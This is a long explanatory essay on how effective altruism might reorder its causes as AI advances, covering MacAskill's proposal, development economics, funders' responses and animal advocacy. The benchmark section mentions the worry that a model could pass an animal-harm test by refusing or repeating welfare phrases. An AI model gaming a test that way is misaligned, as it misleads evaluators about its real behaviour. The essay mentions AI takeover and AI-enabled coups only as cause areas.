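MacAskill supports the principles-first approach but worries that people use it as cover for keeping the causes they already have. He kept meeting people in AI safety who thought the movement had served its purpose by noticing AI about ten years early and could now fade away, and others who wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposes a "third way", in which EA helps make the transition to a society with AGI go well and works on many problems that AI safety usually leaves out. He compares this to the work of the Enlightenment thinkers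 who helped design the institutions of the modern era.

His list of causes keeps the existing ones and adds eleven more, including:

- AI character, which concerns how AI systems should behave, for example whether they should simply follow instructions or have ethical commitments of their own
- digital minds, including the welfare of AI systems and their economic and political rights
- AI-driven persuasion, and AI tools that help people reason and cooperate better
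- AI-enabled coups and the preservation of democracy
- gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence little by little and without a sudden takeover
- space governance

He also gives rough shares:

| Part of the movement | What MacAskill suggests |
|---|---|
| Teaching materials | 30% or more on causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health |
| Public debate online | About 50% on making the transition go well |
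| People's main work | About 15% in the new areas, rising to 30% or more |
| People's future plans | 50% or more considering a move into the new areas within a few years |

Even at 30%, most people would still be working on the older causes. MacAskill expects many of them to disagree with him, and thinks that is healthy. He also wants the movement to be able to cope if AI does not surpass humans within ten years. If the surge in AI investment ended without producing AI that surpasses humans, the chance of it arriving in any later year would fall. He plans to focus on the transition himself for about five years.

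### Why should EA do this work?

His main reason is that some areas are neglected. He estimates that someone starting in technical AI safety could earn about $1 million a year, including shares. Several fellowships train people for such jobs, but hardly anyone trains people to work on AI rights or the governance of space.

MacAskill thinks this matters especially for student groups. A typical member is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028. If AGI arrived by then, that student would be too late to help align it but could still work on how people used it. MacAskill admits that this argument isn't yet decisive. AI safety was attracting students so quickly in 2025 that a campus without a group for it would have missed many recruits.

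He also says that EA has lost its intellectual energy, because experienced members mostly discuss ideas in private and the public forum has become dull. Nick Laing, who had also criticised the 80,000 Hours decision, replied that a movement can do a lot of good without new ideas. He pointed out that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, its largest amount ever. MacAskill answered that movements often lose much of their impact by getting stuck on old priorities, and cited environmentalists who oppose nuclear power.

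Laing's examples show that EA was still achieving a lot, though they don't show that its priorities were right. CEA has since reported that 25% more people engaged with its work in 2025, so the movement isn't fading by that measure either. As a commenter called cb noted, EA's need for fresh topics is a poor reason to choose a cause. People should work on digital minds if that would do a lot of good, whether or not it makes the forum more interesting.

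A better argument for involving EA is that the work needs people with EA's outlook. Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, makes this case in a memo that MacAskill recommends. She argues that nobody yet knows which projects will make AGI go well, so people must judge for themselves and change course often. They will also face moral questions that common sense doesn't settle, such as what rights an AI should have, in an industry where money and power encourage bad answers. A community that openly discusses right and wrong can reward people for resisting those incentives. Koehler thinks that a movement designed for this work might do better, but that EA is close enough and a new one would take too long to build.

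Critics of the memo doubted that EA resists those incentives very well. One called EA's AI safety work a talent programme for Anthropic, because so many promising young people end up at AI companies. Another commenter replied that effective altruists made up more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on, but usually seemed to be less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams that deal with product misuse at leading AI companies. These figures are one person's impressions. Both commenters could be right, since effective altruists may do most of the unglamorous work even if the best-known among them prefer the companies.

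People can also keep EA's method while working on only one problem. When a critic said that 80,000 Hours was treating the search for the best cause as finished, Koehler replied that people have always needed some intermediate goal in order to do good.

### Are the new areas ready?

MacAskill's biggest reservation about his own proposal is that the new areas can't yet absorb many people. He compares these areas to work on pandemics or AI takeover in about 2014. For now, he expects a few people to do research and build organisations while most pursue other careers and wait.

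The shortage doesn't seem to be mainly of money. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said his team was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for. But cb thought people had good reasons to stay away. With few mentors and little feedback, someone who joins a field early can easily do no good, or do harm by pointing it in the wrong direction. The rare people with good enough judgement for such work would also be very useful in AI safety. cb suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it, but still thought it reasonable for them to keep the new areas in mind for a move in three or four years. This is close to what MacAskill recommends for most people.

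People outside EA already work in some of these areas. Commenters pointed out that AI ethicists work on AI and democracy, and that several organisations protect democracy more generally. Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, said he wouldn't want to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers thought like consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results. He feared they would overlook problems that are easier to see in cultures and institutions than in individuals. MacAskill agreed that EA shouldn't be the only hub for this work, but thought it better for EA to do some than for almost nobody to do any.

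Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that some of these problems may depend on philosophical questions, such as what consciousness is, that could take decades to answer. He thinks solving all the problems probably requires a long pause in AI development, and fears that people who build careers on proposed solutions will be reluctant to admit this.

MacAskill also favours slowing AI down, but expects most of the benefit to come early. He thinks extending preparation from six months to a year would help at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty. Wei Dai replied that this changes if several problems all have to be solved. To adapt his example, suppose each of four problems has a 50% chance of being solved without a pause, 75% with a ten-year pause and 87.5% with a twenty-year pause. For any one problem, the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if the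 problems are independent, the chance of solving all four rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

Wei Dai's argument supports working for a pause more than abandoning the new areas, since somebody would have to use the extra time it provided. In April 2026, Michael Dickens asked MacAskill why preparing for a pause wasn't among the top priorities. A pause would need an international agreement and ways to enforce it, and MacAskill's list doesn't include a pause as a separate cause.

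### What if preventing an AI takeover matters most?

Toby Ord showed that a high risk of AI takeover isn't enough to justify neglecting plans for a future in which humans keep control. Suppose there is a 90% chance of takeover and, if humans avoid it, a 90% chance that they waste most of the future's value. The chance of a near-best future is then 1%. Solving either problem completely would raise it to 10%, while halving both risks would raise it to about 30% (0.55 × 0.55).

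MacAskill had a less symmetrical case in mind, with a 90% chance of AI takeover and other problems that would remove half the value of a future in which humans kept control. The expected value is then 5% of the maximum. Eliminating takeover risk would raise it to 50%, while halving both the risk and the loss from other problems would raise it to 41%, though he thinks halving both is probably easier.

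One more worker won't halve any of these problems, so the effect of small changes is a better guide to where that worker should go. In MacAskill's example, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to expected value, while recovering one percentage point of the value lost to other problems adds 0.1. The new areas are the better choice only if a worker can gain more than five times as many percentage points there. That is possible, given how few people work in them, but nobody has measured it.

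RobertM, another commenter, objected for a different reason. He expects superintelligence to take over decisions from humans whether or not it is friendly, so preserving democracy would matter only if it made a friendly superintelligence more likely. Caleb Parikh, who then ran EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, replied that coups and AI persuasion also affect how well people handle the intelligence explosion. Their disagreement depends partly on how long that period lasts. Human institutions would hardly have time to act if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few days, but governments and AI companies would make many important decisions if it took several years.

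### What changed by late 2026?

Surveys from 2024 show what the movement's members wanted before either proposal. About 1,850 people rated causes in that year's EA Survey, and 35% called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty and 21% for animal welfare. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them. On average, respondents wanted about 37% of resources to go to people in the near term, 35% to long-term causes and 24% to animals. They tended to disagree that most of the future's value lies in digital minds.

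Leaders gave more weight to the long term. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, asked 25 of them how EA should divide its resources over five years. On average, they gave 45% to long-term causes, including 27% to AI safety, although individual answers for AI safety ranged from about 5% to 45%. They leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas and strongly agreed that top universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups, which suggests that few wanted the whole movement to focus on AI.

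By February 2026, leaders in work on existential risk were moving towards MacAskill's priorities. In a poll before a private summit, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents also favoured more work on improving the future beyond survival, and leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into misaligned AI. The organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks, and some had read memos arguing for this change before they answered. The poll is therefore weak evidence about EA as a whole, but it supports MacAskill's claim that other leaders share his view.

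MacAskill has concentrated on the new areas. In an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that month, he called AI character the most underrated way of making the future go well. Forethought's page *William MacAskill* lists a March paper on the subject with Tom Davidson, and another with Fin Moorhouse on concrete projects to prepare for AGI. But he hasn't dropped the older causes in public. In March he discussed global health and pandemics as well as AI with Sam Harris (2026), in *EA, AI, and the End of Work*. He also told Yascha Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that a donor can save a child's life for a few thousand dollars, and recommended GiveWell to listeners who wanted to give to global health.

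Funders have moved more cautiously. In August 2026, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund as its Long-Term Future Fund closed. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its managers had decided to step back, and the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they closed it because donors had trusted them personally to spend the money.

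The new fund started with about $1 million and will mostly make grants below $150,000 to people starting new projects. It will support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. EA Funds cites MacAskill's post and is open to the causes he lists, but expects digital minds, flourishing futures and similar topics to receive only a small minority of grants. Most of the money will go to technical AI safety and AI governance, which covers some of his concerns about how society is run after AGI. Small first grants could still help with the shortage of organisations that MacAskill identified. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* says it is too early to judge the fund's work, and plans to evaluate it once there are enough grants to review, most likely in early 2027.

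## How should global health and development work change?

Charities that work on health and poverty could respond to AI in two ways. They could use it in their existing programmes, for instance by giving clinic staff software that checks their diagnoses. Or they could help low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) prepare for a world that AI has changed, which might mean redesigning a tax system or building places to test new medicines. A charity can adopt AI tools without expecting any transition, and can test in a trial whether they work. Preparing for a changed world, however, depends on long-term forecasts, which a trial cannot test.

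### AI tools in clinics and classrooms

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the OECD average. In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gives some of them a tool called AI Consult. The officer types notes as usual, and a language model reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. The officer can ignore the signal.

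Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent him home. With the tool checking her work, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. One story can't show how often the tool helps or misleads.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Officers who had it kept fuller notes and made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. But fewer errors in the records don't necessarily make patients healthier, and the study wasn't a full randomised trial.

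Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or specialist care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

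Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that the tool prevents treatment failures.

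The trial doesn't show that the tool is useless either. The team designed it to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, so at that estimate, each failure avoided would cost about $8. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, which would more than pay for running the model, though not necessarily for the computers and staff it needs.

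Some of the tool's benefit may have been lost because officers often didn't follow its advice. When experts reviewed 2,000 sets of notes, they more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Yet officers fully followed only a fifth of those alerts and ignored nearly a quarter. The experts considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

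The model was GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best available. Penda also audits its own care, so clinics with lower standards might gain more, provided they have electronic records for the software to read.

Other tools have produced clearer results. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in Ghana use by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year's worth of learning, at about $5 per pupil. An AI assistant for small businesses in Kenya helped only owners whose businesses were already doing well, apparently because they were better at choosing which advice to follow.

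AI tools also tend to work less well in settings unlike those they were developed for. A system trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Another, which screens for diabetic eye disease, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. With so little evidence, funders have good reason to treat an AI tool like a new drug and pay for its wide use only after a trial in similar clinics.

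### Disease, heat and poor soils

Better clinics don't necessarily make a country rich. In *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), Rethink Priorities starts with three explanations from development economics for why poor countries stay poor, which concern geography, institutions and trade, and then asks whether AI would help. The paper doesn't cover superintelligence.

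The analysis relies on the idea of a binding constraint, the factor that currently limits the result. Suppose a clinic's staff can diagnose 40 patients a day, but its pharmacy has medicine for only 20. Software that doubles the number of diagnoses won't increase the number of patients treated, because medicine is the binding constraint.

AI looks most useful for overcoming the disadvantages of geography. In the tropics, heat makes people less productive, diseases keep them from work and school, and heavy rain washes nutrients out of the soil. Output per person there was about 70% of the level in temperate countries in 1820 and 25% in 1992.

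Many of these problems come partly from missing knowledge, which AI can help supply. According to Rethink Priorities, neglected tropical diseases account for about 12% of the world's disease burden but less than 1% of spending on research and development. AI could make the search for treatments much cheaper by predicting the shapes of proteins and screening chemical compounds. Plant breeders could use it to develop crops that survive heat and drought. Better weather forecasts help farmers decide how much to plant. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each.

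Each of these benefits depends on something AI doesn't supply. Drug companies will still prefer to develop drugs for patients who can pay, unless a donor or government gives them a reason not to. Clinics need trained staff and regular deliveries, and farmers have to trust the advice.

Even widespread use of AI tools may not speed up economic growth. Rethink Priorities compares them with M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that spread across East Africa. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but the evidence that it raised national productivity is much weaker, because most people used it to make payments rather than to build up capital.

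This is a good reason not to expect AI diagnostics to drive growth in Malawi as factories did in South Korea, but it isn't a reason to stop funding the diagnostics. A child who survives malaria has benefited whether or not the economy grows, and a donor who measures success in lives saved doesn't need to find the binding constraint on growth. But the donor does need to know whether the country will be able to pay its nurses in fifteen years, which depends on its government and economy.

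### What governments might do with AI

Many economists think institutions matter more than geography in determining how rich a country becomes. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that many regions that were rich in 1500 are poor today, and traced this to colonial rulers who set up governments to extract wealth. Parts of Peru whose people the Spanish forced to work in mines are still poorer than their neighbours. If this explanation is right, AI's effect on governments could matter more than everything it does for farming and health care.

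AI can help a government that wants to govern well. Kenya's courts use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has made successful mediation more likely. In Brazil, models predict which local governments are at most risk of corruption, so that auditors know where to look. But software that finds rich tax evaders raises no money if ministers won't collect from them. Where leaders don't act on the results, such tools may do little more than make a government look good. Rethink Priorities advises donors to pay for them only where leaders have shown that they will act.

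AI could also make bad governments worse. A ruler can stay in power by providing schools, roads and jobs, or by preventing opponents from organising. AI makes the second method cheaper, because software that reads messages and recognises faces can do surveillance that once took thousands of informers. Rulers have also tolerated demands for schools and rights partly because they needed people to work. If machines did more of the work, strikes would threaten rulers less, and rulers would gain less from an educated population.

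Demand for minerals is a further danger, because data centres and power grids need copper, cobalt and rare earths, and much of the supply comes from badly governed countries. A ruler with income from mines can buy supporters without taxing or serving anyone else. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies most of the world's cobalt but remains one of the poorest countries. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, rare-earth mining boomed to meet Chinese demand, and the proceeds helped finance the regime.

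The argument about minerals has the most historical support. The argument about workers is more speculative because it depends on far more automation than poor countries have seen. It is also unclear what a health donor could do about any of this. Rethink Priorities suggests studying whether AI companies could adjust governments' access to advanced models based on how those governments promise to use them. It acknowledges that such deals could invite bribery or give foreigners unfair power over those countries.

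### The threat to export-led growth

Most countries that have escaped poverty did so by moving workers from farms into factories. Low wages attract the first orders. Workers and managers then learn on the job, and firms move on to more valuable products. Factories in poor countries have also tended to catch up with the world's best, even where institutions are weak. Manufacturing has been the most promising route out of poverty for badly governed countries, so losing it would hurt them most.

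Automation could close this route. Suppose the labour for a jacket costs $8 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one, and shipping costs $1. Labour and shipping from the poor country total $3, so the order goes there. If a machine can then do the same work anywhere for $2.50, making the jacket in the rich country becomes cheapest because it avoids shipping. The poor country loses the order even though nobody there has bought a machine, and the next poor country never gets its first order.

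The route from farming to factory work was narrowing before modern AI. Between 1990 and 2018, manufacturing in poor countries caught up mainly in a small group of modern firms that employed few people. Many of those who left farming went into informal services, such as street trading, where productivity is low and grows slowly.

Some economists hoped that countries could export services instead, as India and the Philippines have done with call centres and back-office work. AI is already good at much of this work. The World Bank reports that on one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. But some studies find that AI increases outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive, and others find no effect. In India, employers have posted fewer openings for the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI, especially at entry level, where people would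 learn to do more skilled work.

The World Bank is more hopeful overall. It estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in LMICs, compared with 14.2% in rich countries. It also estimates that AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in LMICs more productive. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, argues that LMICs can benefit from small, cheap tools without building large models of their own.

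The 4.5% figure doesn't settle the argument about exports, because it covers only generative AI. It leaves out, for example, a seamstress who loses work when her foreign customer buys robots. Outsourcing also matters more than its share of jobs suggests, because it provides middle-class work and supports other businesses. The Bank itself projects that AI will affect about a quarter of jobs in LMICs by 2035 if progress is moderate, and more than half if AI can also do routine factory and farm tasks.

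### Would poor countries fall further behind?

For much of the past fifty years, many poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones. *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (United Nations Development Programme, 2025) warns that AI could reverse this. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) gives two reasons. Rich countries have the electricity, data and skills to gain more from AI, and they can afford to retrain people who lose their jobs. Countries such as Viet Nam and the Philippines have less money to support these workers.

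Figures in the World Bank report suggest a milder outcome. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises annual growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Poorer economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. At the original rates, the ratio of rich countries' output to poor countries' output would halve in about 25 years. At the higher rates, it would take about 56. Both groups would be richer than without AI, but income per person would converge even more slowly than total output because populations grow faster in poor countries.

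These figures don't assume anything close to an intelligence explosion, but they do depend on how quickly people in poor countries start using AI. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. In low-income countries, however, far fewer people are online, and only 0.7% of those who are had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries.

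### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving invited applications for work on these problems. In the call, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, it admits that the vast majority of its work on health and growth doesn't account for the possibility of transformative AI. It is offering $10–30 million for preparation, not for AI tools or for preventing a catastrophe.

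The call describes four possible futures, which could overlap:

- AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and approval and distribution become the main obstacles.
- AI speeds up some parts of research, such as designing molecules, but has much less effect on laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing.
- Growth explodes, so the world could end poverty quickly if someone distributed the gains.
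- AI removes a step on the usual path out of poverty, as factories return to rich countries and software replaces exported services.

Several of the sample projects respond to the last of these. A country that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages would lose 10% of its revenue if total wages fell by 20%, just as more people needed help. Coefficient Giving suggests a 12-to-18-month research programme, covering three or four countries, on how governments with weak tax offices could rely more on taxes on consumption, digital services and income from capital.

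Another sample project would place a small team inside a government to redesign its cash transfers. Many cash transfer schemes look for signs of long-term poverty, such as a mud floor, so they could easily miss a call-centre worker who lives in a decent flat but lost her whole income last month. A third project would track pay, hours and employment in outsourcing, transcription and content moderation every quarter, to give governments some warning of which future they were heading for.

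For the medical scenarios, the call suggests building up clinical trials and drug regulators in LMICs before new treatments arrive. A simplified example shows how this could change a grant. Suppose a funder wants more drugs for a group of tropical diseases. In a normal decade, researchers produce two candidate drugs, and the region has three trial places, each of which can test one drug. With fast AI progress, researchers produce twelve candidates. The funder can pay chemists to find one more candidate or pay for four more trial places. The number of drugs tested is the smaller of the number of candidates and the number of places.

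| | Drugs tested with no grant | With one more candidate | With four more trial places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal decade | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast AI progress | 3 | 3 | 7 |

In a normal decade, the chemists add one tested drug and the trial places add none. With fast progress, the chemists add none and the trial places add four. If p is the probability of fast progress, the trial places are the better choice when

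4 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 20%. So a funder who thinks fast progress is less likely than not should still choose the trial places if she gives it, say, a 30% chance. The numbers are invented, but a real funder could replace them with estimates of her own. She would also have to consider the fourth scenario. If the health ministry's revenue collapsed, it might not be able to buy any of the drugs, and work on the tax system might have to come first.

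Most of these projects are plans for more research or new organisations, and it will take years to learn whether they help anyone. Coefficient Giving partly guards against this by saying it is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact. The call includes work on trade and industrial policy, which Rethink Priorities had asked for. One sample programme would identify which industries particular countries should bet on if exporting clothes or office work is no longer profitable.

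### The case for carrying on as before

GiveWell, the charity evaluator, is mostly expanding its existing work. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026. GiveWell says it is growing because it expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years and because needs far exceed what it can now fund. Neither reason depends on a forecast of how AI will affect poor countries.

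*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how GiveWell staff asked AI models to criticise their work in six areas. One useful suggestion was that better housing might explain some of the fall in deaths that GiveWell attributes to bed nets.

The strongest argument for this approach is that its best programmes work quickly. A bed net starts protecting a child as soon as a family hangs it, whichever forecast about AI in 2035 proves right. Those forecasts disagree enormously. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 1% over a decade, while optimists expected 7% or more. AI has improved very quickly since then, but it's still unclear how soon it will change whole economies. Firms in six developing countries told the World Bank they expected AI to raise their output by between 2% and 21% in three years, depending on how fast it developed.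 Schellekens begins his presentation by warning about such predictions, recalling that Thomas Edison expected films to replace books in schools.

A funder who finds all this too uncertain can reasonably keep buying nets, vaccines and malaria medicine. The case for continuing is weaker for programmes such as deworming, which pay off largely through higher wages decades later. OscarD showed that these programmes lose much of their estimated value if GiveWell raises its discount rate modestly. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* spent less time on the part of the rate that allows for upheavals than on other parts, partly because the reviewers expected progress on it to be hard. That part is worth revisiting now that AI is improving faster.

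Waiting for better evidence also has risks when preparation is slow, because a country can't train drug regulators or reform its taxes in the year it discovers that it needs to. But preparing needn't take much from existing programmes. Even $30 million is only 3% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has committed to GiveWell's recommendations.

Some preparation would be worth paying for even if the forecasts turned out to be wrong. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and almost nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds can't read a simple text. Electricity and literacy would make these children better off in any of Coefficient Giving's four futures, and children who lack them will find most AI tools hard to use.

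## How should animal advocacy change?

Animal advocates began to organise around AI in 2023, three years before Coefficient Giving asked for proposals on health and development. Planning is harder for them in one respect, because an animal charity can't be sure that the farms it wants to reform will still exist in 2040, whereas a health charity can assume that people will still need medicine.

### A young field

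People in effective altruism began discussing how AI might affect animals in the late 2010s. In 2023 some of them met at a conference called Artificial Intelligence, Animals, and Conscious Machines, and animal advocates opened a discussion channel on Hive, an online community for their movement. Late that year organisers founded AI for Animals, now called Sentient Futures, which became the field's first hub. Its largest conference, in 2025, drew more than 300 people. More than 300 people have completed the FutureKind fellowship, a training programme on the subject.

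These numbers cover a broad field that includes AI tools for campaigners, attempts to decode animal communication, and the welfare of digital minds. In 2025, at most about a dozen people spent any of their full-time work on what transformative AI would mean for animals, and a few dozen more occasionally wrote about it or volunteered. Nearly all of the dozen worked on courses, conferences and coordination.

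A field that trains hundreds of people needs projects for them, but few exist. *A list of feasible transformative AI x animals interventions* collects ideas that two full-time staff could try with a year's funding, whether or not the ideas look beneficial. It tentatively concludes that even the most appealing ones depend on judgement calls made with little information.

### Six options

In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Jamie Harris (2025) urges advocates who think AI could transform the world by about 2030 not to carry on as usual, and offers six alternatives.

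| Option | How it would help | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Seek quick results | Animals suffer less before AI changes farming | The work pays off within a few years, and nobody can predict or influence what comes later |
| Steer how AI changes farming | Good technology meets fewer obstacles, and bad uses meet more | Advocates can foresee the changes and act before others settle the rules |
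| Shape AI values | AI systems, or the people who control them, give animals more weight | The effect carries over to later systems, and those values decide how animals live |
| Build capacity | The movement has money and skills ready when it knows more | Small organised groups can still influence events by then |
| Move to AI welfare | AIs that can suffer get protection | Some AIs will be sentient, and early campaigns won't discredit the cause |
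| Move to AI safety | The transition goes better for all sentient beings | Advocates' skills transfer, and a safer transition is also better for animals |

Under the first option, a charity that wanted quick results would have to drop some of its usual work, because many corporate campaigns take three to five years to help any animals. Harris would prefer it to work directly with producers, as the Shrimp Welfare Project does with shrimp farmers. But he likes the first option least of the six, because he thinks abolishing factory farming before transformative AI arrives would matter far more in the long run than a few years of reduced suffering. That is true only if the state of farming when transformative AI arrives influences what happens afterwards.

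To steer how AI changes farming, advocates could help cultivated meat meet religious dietary rules, or fight a possible EU-wide ban on it before it is cheap enough to sell widely. They could also seek laws against factory farms on other planets. In 2022, a North Carolina programme called "Nuggets in Mars" trained teachers to cover animal farming in space. Harris considers factory farming in space a fairly small risk because he expects most future people to be digital and not need meat.

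Capacity includes financial reserves, which would let a charity act quickly at a decisive moment without first persuading its funders. Reserves are most useful if AI disrupts society but pressure groups can still influence decisions. If a single AI or a handful of people make all the decisions, a well-funded charity may have nobody to lobby.

Harris favours AI welfare groups, such as Eleos AI, that put research before publicity. AI welfare researchers see some value in cooperating privately with animal advocates, but would keep the two movements separate because animal advocacy has reputational problems of its own. On AI safety, Harris suggests that people who have campaigned against food companies could run similar campaigns against AI companies. Harris, a vegan and an animal advocate for more than a decade, has moved into AI safety, AI welfare and building the effective altruism movement.

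### A more cautious review

A month before Harris's post, Vaintrob and West published their review, which the charity Anima International had commissioned. Both mostly think about AI and don't work on animal welfare. They concluded that radical changes to the field aren't yet warranted, mainly because they struggled to find concrete projects that looked promising.

They separate work that helps animals while the world is still fairly normal from work meant to help them after AI has transformed the world. For the normal period, they favour using AI to speed up what charities already do. Software could check whether companies keep their welfare pledges, staff could learn to use AI in their daily work, and fundraisers could approach donors who have invested in AI. This fits with how heavily they discount benefits that take ten years or more to arrive.

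Meat companies can buy the same AI tools as animal advocates. Software that finds the most persuasive argument for a welfare law can do the same for the law's opponents, and the industry usually has more money for lobbying. Advocates gain an advantage only where they use AI better or sooner than their opponents. They may manage this in some areas, because a small charity can change its methods faster than a company that has invested in barns and slaughterhouses.

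Vaintrob and West are sceptical of most projects aimed at the transformed world, but they want someone to keep watching for laws and agreements that could lock in harmful practices. They single out the United States because they think parts of its law are unusually likely to survive the transition. They also want long-range planning to focus more on wild animals, because they expect most animal farming to end.

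They don't recommend spending large sums on either yet. They suggest resources that charities can redirect later and more exploratory research, since many of the ideas had received less than a month of work from the whole field. They advise against building a mass movement around AI and animals, and against committing to narrow plans such as locking in a particular set of values. They also suspect that some projects with no explicit link to animals would help animals more in the long run than anything in the review. One example might be AI tools that help people reason well and act on their own morals.

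Harris endorses most of this advice on capacity, but he thinks a real chance of transformative AI by 2030 is reason enough to change strategy now. Vaintrob and West want a specific reason to expect that a new project will do lasting good. Their standard seems better for an established charity with a record of helping animals, because such a charity can't yet name a better use for its staff.

### AI on farms

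Precision livestock farming uses cameras, microphones and other sensors to monitor animals, and software to detect illness, adjust feed or control the air in a barn. *What could AI mean for animals?*, from Lewis Bollard's newsletter, describes optimists who imagine robots meeting every need of the remaining farm animals. Pessimists expect AI to remove the last few limits on how badly farms can treat them. Disease is one of those limits, because a farmer who crowds chickens too tightly risks losing the flock. Software that caught infections on the first day would make crowding safer for the business.

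The same cameras could help advocates. If laws or buyers gave outsiders access to the footage, charities could continuously check whether a farm kept its promises. They could also demand measured results, such as fewer injuries, in addition to better housing. But companies might argue that constant monitoring makes cage-free housing unnecessary. A system that improved welfare might also make the farm more profitable, which would hinder campaigners who hope to end animal farming by making it more expensive.

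Some advocates want to campaign against harmful uses of the technology. Vaintrob and West advise against it, partly because lobbying for regulation takes years and AI may change farming again before the lobbying succeeds. But a campaign with a large enough benefit would still be worthwhile under their own discount. With a 10% yearly chance of obsolescence, a law that took effect in five years would keep 59% of its expected benefit in its first year and 35% five years later.

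Their other reasons are stronger. They think the technology may be very hard to fight, and they found no specific campaign that looked promising, although they call this part of their review extremely shallow. They would still support quick wins, so a campaigner with a winnable proposal, such as a limit on crowding that applied regardless of which sensors a farm used, could accept all of their reasoning and go ahead.

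### How models treat animals

People who want to shape AI values need to know how current models treat animals, so researchers have built several benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. *Road to AnimalHarmBench* (Kaņepājs and Li, 2025) describes the first, which measures the risk that a model's answers will lead to harm to animals. Sentient Futures and Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small research group, built its successor, ANIMA. CaML thought a model could do well on the first test by refusing to answer or by repeating phrases about welfare. ANIMA asks about realistic situations in farming, research or town planning. Another AI then marks each answer pass or fail on up to 13 points, such as whether it recognises evidence that an animal can suffer.

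*An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* tested the benchmark's scale by giving one model, Qwen3-32B, two opposite roles: a follower of Descartes, who saw animals as machines, and an opponent of all discrimination by species. The scores should have been close to 0 and 1, but the usable range was only about 0.56 to 0.84. With no role, the model scored 0.79 even though it often recommended animal products without mentioning the animals. ANIMA ranked the three versions correctly, so it can help people compare models, but a high score doesn't mean that a model shows much consideration for animals in its answers.

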